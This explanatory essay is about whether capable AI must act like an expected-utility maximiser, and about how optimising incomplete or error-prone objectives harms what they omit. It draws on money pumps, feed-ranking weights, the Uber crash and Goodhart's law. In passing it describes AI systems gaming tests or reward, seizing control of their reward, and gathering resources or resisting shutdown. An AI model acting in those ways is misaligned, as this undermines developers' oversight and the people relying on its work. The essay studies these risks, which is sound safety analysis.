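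The fish is A, the hall is B, and A− is the fish with a bill for 1. The council prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either one. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the council may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the council may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

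The council didn't have to accept the second swap, though. Thornley suggests that such an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The council has turned down A, so under this rule it refuses A− and keeps the hall. It doesn't prefer A− to the hall, so by its own preferences it loses nothing by refusing.

The rule always leaves the agent at least one acceptable option if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and doesn't prefer in circles. If every option after a swap were worse than what it already had, it would have foreseen this and refused the swap. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still end up with A−, but its ignorance then contributes at least as much to that outcome as the gap in its preferences.

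The result also weakens the case for transitivity and independence, because the best available money pumps for them assume completeness. Some researchers hope to use preferential gaps to build systems that accept being shut down.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that Thornley would have to argue harder against completeness, and against other possible ways of constructing the pump. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model what an AI does. The council's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that. A council that started with the hall and never turned down the fish may trade the hall for A−, while one that gave up the fish to get the hall won't. The choice depends on how the council got the hall, so no utility function over fish, halls and bills alone can describe it.

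Bales himself objects to continuity, and nobody has a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Each penny buys the agent a lower risk of disaster, so this isn't a certain loss, though it looks extravagant.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if each axiom had its own money pump, it might not be worth protecting an advanced AI against all of them. Bales points to company boards. Suppose three directors must choose a site for a factory. One ranks Leeds above York above Hull, another ranks York above Hull above Leeds, and the third ranks Hull above Leeds above York. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds. The board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent, so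 a trader could in theory use a money pump against it. Companies still use majority votes despite fierce competition, presumably because this almost never loses them money.

Protection against money pumps has limited benefits because a money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and has the right things to offer. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie. An AI that satisfied every axiom of expected-utility theory would still lose money to someone who fed it false information or understood the market better.

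Protecting itself also takes an AI computation, even if it aims only for approximate consistency, and it could put that effort into learning more about the stock market instead. Bales adds that an AI with circular preferences may not want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the first AI considers harmful.

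More intelligence may not bring more consistency either. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, possibly because people make finer distinctions that they have to keep consistent.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would not be enough to predict what an AI will do. The agent in the money pump can itself be described as a maximiser. It may value C most at noon, B most at one o'clock and A most at two, in which case it paid 3 and got what it wanted each time. This is Shah's point again. Prediction requires first knowing something about which outcomes the AI distinguishes and cares about, and the coherence argument was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

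### What survives

The theorem still holds. The money pump also still works against circular preferences if the agent cares only about what it ends up with and meets a trader who can exploit it. Bales thinks a weaker conclusion is also justified, that efforts to make AI competent will push it towards acting like an expected-utility maximiser, mostly in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

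Grace (2021) defends a similar idea in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Even if coherence arguments don't rule out a behaviour, they can show that an agent has some reason to avoid it. An agent that partly pursues some outcome gets less of it by wasting resources on circular trades, so it is under some pressure to stop.

Training can supply this pressure even if the agent doesn't reflect. Suppose developers reward a gritting agent for safe roads and low fuel use. A policy that sends a lorry back and forth between two depots will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. A utility function could value the journeys themselves, but this reward doesn't favour a policy that acts on it. Developers increasingly train language-model agents in this way, for example by checking whether finished code passes its tests. This is a better reason than the theorem to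 expect goal-directed agents, but it depends on how developers train them, and a system that only imitates text doesn't face the same pressure.

The pressure may also produce much less than a single utility function covering all of a system's choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that rational agents need not have globally coherent preferences, and that developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. An assistant could trade price against travel time consistently whenever it books flights, and speed against readability whenever it writes code, without ever comparing flight time with code readability. A trader who could swap flights for code might exploit this gap, but the assistant's users cannot offer such trades.

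### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have begun to test how coherent language models' choices are. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asks whether a single utility function can account for a model's stated preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then fitted an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

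Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

More capable models gave answers that fitted this pattern better. Their preferences were clearer and less often circular, with circular preferences falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The utility they gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. *Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems emerge as models grow, and that developers should study and control them.

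The result is evidence that a utility function can usefully summarise these answers. The fit isn't the trivial kind that Shah describes, because the fitted function has only two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 possible pairs. The result doesn't show that the models calculate expected utilities, or that they would act on the same preferences during a long task.

The format of the questions also affects what researchers can detect. If a model has to pick one of two outcomes, a preferential gap looks the same as finding the two about equally good. Researchers could look for gaps by improving one option slightly and checking whether the model's choices change. A model that always picks the option listed first will also look perfectly indifferent once researchers average over both orders of the options.

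In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested similar survey methods for attributing cultural values to language models. They found that the answers varied a great deal with how the questions were presented. A utility function fitted to one form of question may therefore fail on another. Checking this takes fairly little work and helps researchers find out how much the function describes the model rather than the survey.

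### Systematic and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, approaches coherence through mistakes. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. A system with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. The researchers therefore gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

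average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

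Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models in the study. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent. The researchers expect the failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

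Incoherence, though, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, the random part, so it can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 13 to 3, but incoherence rises from 0.31 to 0.67. Inconsistent results also don't rule out a stable goal, since a weak chess player can lose in many different ways while trying to win every game.

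The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different things. *Utility Engineering* uses single choices between short descriptions, while *The Hot Mess of AI* includes tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A model could express stable preferences when asked and still act erratically over a long task. Evidence from long tasks matters more for agents, but it measures departures from the right answer to an assigned task, so it reveals little about the goals a model would pursue if nobody had assigned it a task.

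### Which risks need an explicit maximiser?

Much of the worry about optimisers doesn't depend on explicit calculation.

| Risk | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The system ignores something that its score leaves out | Training or selection for a high score |
| It uses a flaw in the score that paid off in training | Training or selection for a high score |
| It takes control of its own reward | An aim of getting reward |
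| It gathers resources or resists shutdown in order to achieve something else | Goals about later outcomes, and some ability to plan |
| It causes harm through erratic behaviour | None of these |

A coding agent can learn to write programs that only return the answers the tests expect if similar programs earned a high reward during training, even if it never calculates an expected utility. Explicit search makes a difference when the flaw in the tests is new, because a planner can find and use a flaw that no earlier system tried.

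Shah argues that a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous when the system has goals. If a function assigns a 1 or a 0 to every possible history of the world, one wrong entry might mean only that somebody needlessly stubs a toe. But an error in a general goal, such as what counts as a safe road, affects every decision that depends on it. Shah is right about where the worst errors lie, but such an error can cause harm through a trained policy as well as a planner, because the developers will have rewarded the wrong thing thousands of times.

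Even an explicit maximiser has no reason to take control of its reward unless its objective is the recorded reward or cost itself. Suppose a gritting planner could set all its recorded costs to zero. This change would score perfectly on the records the planner would have afterwards, but a planner that scores the change by its present costs would predict icy roads and crashes, and leave the records alone.

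Whether a system gathers resources and resists shutdown depends on the scope of its goals. A chess program that maximises its chance of winning the current game has no use for a second computer once the game is over. Bales describes a utility function that counts every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A capable program with that function would always have a use for more computers and a reason to keep running. Both programs explicitly maximise utility, but a language-model agent that planned fairly well towards a similarly open-ended goal would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it calculated no utilities.

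## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

A system that is good at getting a high score can damage things that the score leaves out, whether or not it calculates expected utilities. In a 2014 online discussion of AI risk, Russell argued that the effect on these things is often much more one-sided than a haphazard mix of gains and losses. If a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because even a tiny gain on the objective outweighs any loss in what the objective omits.

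Suppose the road authority's program could also choose how much salt to spread, and salt was free. If each extra kilogram prevented a penny's worth of crashes, the program would fill every lorry. It would do so no matter how many fish the salt killed in the river, because its objective doesn't include fish.

### Two goods and ten units

Suppose people have ten units of a resource, such as land, to divide between two goods. One good gets x units and the other gets y. The true value to people is √x + √y, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. At the start, each good gets three units and four are unused. Someone then installs a system that maximises x alone.

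| x | y | Unused | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.97 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the system uses the spare units, and true value rises by about a quarter. At (7, 3) true value is within about 2% of its maximum, 4.47 at (5, 5). After that, x can rise only if y falls. Moving the last unit from y to x adds 0.16 to true value through x and subtracts 1 through y, but the objective includes only the gain.

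True value stays above its starting level until y has fallen to about 0.1, so anyone judging the system by its results up to then would call it an improvement. If y falls further, true value drops below where it started, even though x is still rising.

Russell said "often" because this depends on x and y competing for the same resource. If producing x required some y, as a factory requires healthy workers, the system would keep enough y to produce x. If y used a different resource, the system might never affect it.

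Even a badly chosen weight can prevent most of the damage. If the objective is √x + 0.5√y, which gives y half the weight it should have, the system settles at x = 8 and y = 2 and achieves 95% of the best possible value. But with a weight of 0.1, y gets only about 0.1 units, and true value ends up almost where it started.

### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They describe the world by L attributes that people care about, and give a robot a proxy, a measurable objective that mentions only some of them. Their main assumptions are:

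- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- All the attributes share a limit. Possible states satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so reducing one attribute always makes room for more of another.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with each attribute it mentions, and ignores the others.
- The robot continues until the proxy gets as close as it can to its highest possible value, or grows without limit.

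If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the room this creates to raise one the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

The more important theorem gives conditions under which this leaves people worse off. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. The boundedness condition roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when there are diminishing returns. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning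 to some fixed level.

In the two-goods example, y can't fall below zero, so true value never falls below 3.16. Unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse, such as pollution or debt.

The theorem holds for any search method and any choice of attributes, so a designer who still leaves some attributes out can't escape it by picking better ones to include. But its assumptions are strong. In reality, many things don't trade off against each other. An exam-timetabling program, for example, can't reduce clashes by using up library books. Real systems also stop well short of the highest possible score, and we can't tell from the theorem how soon the losses begin.

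One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant. In the example, it could then go from (3, 3) to (7, 3) but no further, so every gain in x would be a real gain. This is difficult because the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. At (7, 3), one more unit of y would add 0.27 to true value, while one more unit of x would add only 0.18, so people would tell the robot to maximise y and stop it near (5, 5). Changing the proxy is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shape of the utility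 function and the limit, but the robot must then meet the requirements of both.

### How a feed scores a post

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, and the other two can fall to zero, the feed ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, for a total of 14.1. Companies will fairly predictably leave out community well-being rather than revenue, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

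Real feeds start from a similar difficulty. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms aim to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that this aim is too general to determine which post to show next. Platforms therefore predict specific actions and add them up:

score = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × P(the user takes action i).

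The probabilities come from a trained model, and people choose the weights w.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive scrolling and watching. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If an insulting political post has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a significant comment, it scores 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.12 and ranks above the photo.

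The weight on comments did account for conversation between people, which earlier versions had undervalued. But a comment in a quarrel scored the same as one between friends. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread better.

Facebook responded by changing the weights. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the company cut the value of an angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in early 2020, and to zero that September. After the last cut, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. But in the example, that cut lowers the insulting post's score only to 0.92, still more than twice the photo's, because most of the post's points come from comments.

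A company that adds a consideration by changing a weight can remove it just as easily. In 2021 Facebook began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Four years later its parent company, Meta, said it would go back to treating political posts from accounts that people follow more like other posts.

### X's published formula

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter released the weights in a separate file because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code.

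*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the first published values. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to 75. Predicted complaints counted against a post. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, gives a user's report of a post a weight of about −369, so at these values one expected report cancels about 14 expected replies.

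Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. But the weight helps only with posts that people dislike enough to report or dismiss, and a reader who enjoys an insult to the other party will probably do neither.

X released the code for a new version of its algorithm in January 2026. Elon Musk promised to publish updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation that came with the code, reports that engineers had removed every hand-made feature and most of the hand-written rules. They were replaced by a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, which predicts how each user will respond to each post. In the May 2026 version, xAI still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

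X therefore changed the predictive model substantially but kept the same form of objective. The newer score also includes a prediction of whether a user will linger on a post. In 2023, Narayanan had been glad to find no such term, because people linger on trashy posts that they would never share.

### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what effect Twitter's ranking had beyond people's own choice of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like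 it.

The differences below are in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Algorithm's posts compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
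| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet users barely preferred its posts overall, and they liked its political posts less than those they would have seen without it. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what users say they want, at least for politics.

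Milli and colleagues then tried the obvious fix, scoring each post 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted posts like it. They built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty posts. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it showed fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, because many people were happy to see it.

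When the researchers added a term that broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and didn't show people more posts from their own side. Somebody had to decide that hostility was bad even when readers wanted it, and that judgement could not have come from user surveys.

The audit has limits. It covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A platform also has far more than twenty posts to choose from. Milli and colleagues mention a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility after up to three months, though that study couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post. The evidence that engagement ranking selects divisive posts is much better than the evidence that it makes people more hostile in the long run.

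Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring, tradition and security. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The results were largely the same when the study was repeated, except that the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

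Replies may explain part of this. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People who argue with a post may therefore be shown more like it. The study didn't test this explanation causally, and it predates X's 2026 system.

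### Missing from the objective or from the predictions

Some bad decisions come from faulty predictions rather than an incomplete objective. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and after each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. As a result, it didn't predict in time that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

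This was mainly a gap in the predictive model. Suppose a planner's objective assigns a cost of 10 million to hitting a pedestrian and 10 to braking hard. The planner should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above one in a million. If the model predicts a probability of zero, the planner keeps going, even if the collision cost is raised to 10 billion.

We can tell the two kinds of gap apart by asking what the system would do with perfect predictions. Uber's car would have slowed down in time. A feed that predicted every reply perfectly would find quarrels even more reliably, so a better model, such as X's, doesn't fix an objective that leaves something out.

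The Uber case involved a judgement about costs as well as a failure of prediction. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. The company had also disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The engineers were trading the risk of a late stop against the risk of a needless one, though they did so because the predictions were unreliable. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

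Engineers need different checks for the two gaps. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* distinguishes verification, which shows that a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which concerns whether a system that meets them still has unwanted effects. A feed that ranks posts exactly by its published weights passes verification, but the audits suggest that it isn't valid. A car that drives on because it wrongly predicts an empty road could also pass verification, and so could the gritting system if it followed its hospital-road rule using a wrong forecast.

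Adding something missing to the objective may also require a better model, as it did with salt in the river. A term for community well-being won't improve any decision until the platform can predict how a post affects that well-being.

### Does the problem grow?

*Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) proposes that as systems that learn from reward become more general and more autonomous, designing a reward that produces the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult.

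The systems in earlier sections fit this rule. The University of British Columbia's exam program can only assign exams to times and rooms, so it can damage little that its objective leaves out, and staff can check the timetable before exams begin. A feed decides what millions of people read, and nobody approves each choice. A language-model agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account can affect most of what a person could from the same computer. Its designers have to anticipate many more side effects, and because fewer people check its actions, they have to rely more on the reward to prevent those effects.

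The main reply is that developers no longer have to write the reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. A rater will usually mark down a plan that poisons a river even if no engineer mentioned rivers. A reward model built from a language model also starts with much of what people have written about right and wrong.

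A good reply to the argument from omitted variables is that a learned reward may depend at least slightly on nearly everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a proxy that ignores some attributes completely, whereas the errors in such a reward are in the weights. In the two-goods example, a weight that was wrong by half reduced the value by only 5%.

A learned reward captures only what its data contain. Social media feeds already learn from billions of human actions, and they learn what people react to. Raters also can't penalise harm they don't notice, such as a security flaw in a program that seems to work.

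Small errors in a learned reward can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a final goal or stay at an intermediate one that has no value in itself. Suppose the final goal earns 100 but can be reached only about once every 100 steps, an average of about 1 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 for each step at the intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. The error is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, and a rater could easily make it because people often approve of visible progress.

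Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if its objective scores outcomes, even if that objective is learned. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold. The threshold lies between the value of acting with no information and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary objective. For example, a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid would need great competence to do serious damage, but would do little harm by acting at random because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

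The proof depends on how much information people can give. The designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits about human preferences to specify a safe objective. One comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons provide at most about 12 kilobytes.

Comparisons aren't the only source of information, however small that figure looks. A language model's training text contains trillions of words, many of them about what people value. The theorem can't show whether that is enough, because the answer depends on how complicated human preferences are. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the objective is fixed, that the agent maximises it perfectly, and that nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present. They acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless, and that developers could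 typically fix them by changing the objective.

Developers can make such a change only after someone notices the problem, and it is harder to notice with a learned reward. Like a learned driving planner, a reward model has no labelled weights to look up. To find out whether it counts harm to rivers, a developer has to think of rivers in the first place, then give it plans that would poison one and see how it scores them.

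## Why can a stronger optimiser do worse with the same objective?

Suppose a reward model scores most plans about right but gives one plan in a thousand a far higher score than it deserves. A system that compares ten plans will probably not come across any overrated plans, but a system that compares 10,000 will almost certainly come across several and choose one of them, because it takes the plan with the highest score. The same objective is therefore a much worse guide for the system that compares more plans.

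Researchers use the term "optimisation pressure" for the intensity of the search. Whether more of it helps depends largely on the errors in the scores. If the errors are small and well-behaved, results keep improving, though by less than the scores do. Otherwise, results improve for a while and then get worse.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased, meaning right on average.

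Suppose the road authority's program compares plans for gritting its forty roads. The plans' true values, in thousands and relative to an average plan, are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program's estimate of each plan's value includes an independent error, also normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | Estimated value of the chosen plan | Its true value on average |
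|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Because values and errors vary equally, on average half of a high estimate comes from the plan's value and half from error. The gap between estimate and result grows from 1.09 when the program compares ten plans to 2.29 when it compares 1,000. But the best-looking of 1,000 plans is also worth more than twice as much as the best-looking of ten. The curse is therefore a reason for the authority to distrust the estimate, but not to compare fewer plans.

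*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't need normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the program overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best one. The error for the truly best option averages zero, because nobody picked that option for its estimate.

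The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because their estimates then differ only by chance. If the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the disappointment averages 0.85 for three such options and 1.54 for ten. If the three options instead have true values of −1, 0 and 1, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation. Most of the corrected figures are substantially larger.

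Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the ice forecast is too pessimistic and makes every plan look worse by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The curse comes from errors that differ between options, because those determine which option is chosen.

Better prediction also helps. If the standard deviation of the errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the best-looking of 1,000 plans has an estimated value of 3.62 and a true value of 2.90, so the disappointment falls from 2.29 to 0.72. A smarter system may therefore suffer less from the optimiser's curse, provided that the errors come from its predictive model and not its objective.

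### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis, called the prior mean. When values and errors are both normal,

corrected value = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) / (1 + error variance / value variance).

In the gritting example the prior mean is 0 and both variances are 1, so the program should halve every estimate. The best-looking of ten plans then has a corrected value of 1.09, which matches its average true value.

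The correction can change which plan comes first when the program estimates some plans more accurately than others. Halving every estimate would leave the order unchanged. Suppose plan A has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and plan B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The corrected value of A is 3 / 5 = 0.6, and that of B is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so the authority should choose B. Without the correction, a program that searches widely will tend to choose plans whose value it estimates poorly.

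The correction needs a prior mean and both variances. An authority can estimate these from records of hundreds of past plans, but not for an entirely new kind of plan. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing between charities, argues that such corrections are often unrealistic and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. The corrections work best where similar decisions come up often. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

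Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a value that would be good enough and picks the option whose estimate can be off by the most standard deviations before the value falls below that level. If the authority needs a value of at least 0.5, plan A's estimate can be off by (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 standard deviations and plan B's by (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, so B is again the better choice. If it needs at least 2, A is the better choice because B's estimate is already below that. Someone still has to choose the required value, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

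### Heavy-tailed errors

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 also contains a data-entry mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, that makes its estimated value enormous. The mistake has nothing to do with the plan's true value, so on average these plans are no better or worse than the others. If the program evaluates any of them, it will choose one.

| Plans compared | True value without data-entry mistakes | True value with them |
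|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With the mistakes, the result is best when the program compares somewhere between 100 and 200 plans. With 10,000 plans, it does no better than picking one at random. If the mistakes also tended to hide bad plans whose true value is −5, the average result would be about −2.3 with 1,000 plans and −5 with 10,000.

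*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem for language models trained on a learned reward. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

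Suppose a plan has a reward of 6, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If value and error are both normal with the same spread, the most likely explanation is 3 of each, because two moderately unusual numbers are more likely than one very unusual one. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value isn't, the most likely explanation is an error of about 6 and an ordinary value. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both cases by studying how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the value and the error's tail is light enough, this average rises without limit, as long as value has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average falls back to the average across all options.

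Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, but this may not help if the errors in its reward are heavy-tailed. The model can give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer whose reward is far too high. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty and no gain in usefulness.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, and mostly found that they don't. They had one model score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and another score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, though the second model's scores for random fragments were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, and the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33.

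This is good evidence that catastrophic results of this kind weren't imminent for those two models. But both were small by current standards, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of the value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. For example, if raters like confident answers, a reward model may overrate confident answers that hide a mistake.

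### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse.
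- Extremal: the search reaches unusual situations in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. Salt on the road goes with safety over the normal range, but tipping out a whole bag adds salt without adding safety.
- Causal: the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one does nothing for the other. Villages with more grit bins may have fewer crashes because they have active councils, in which case extra bins won't help.
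- Adversarial: someone else learns of the measure and games it. A contractor paid according to a salt sensor may salt only the sensor.

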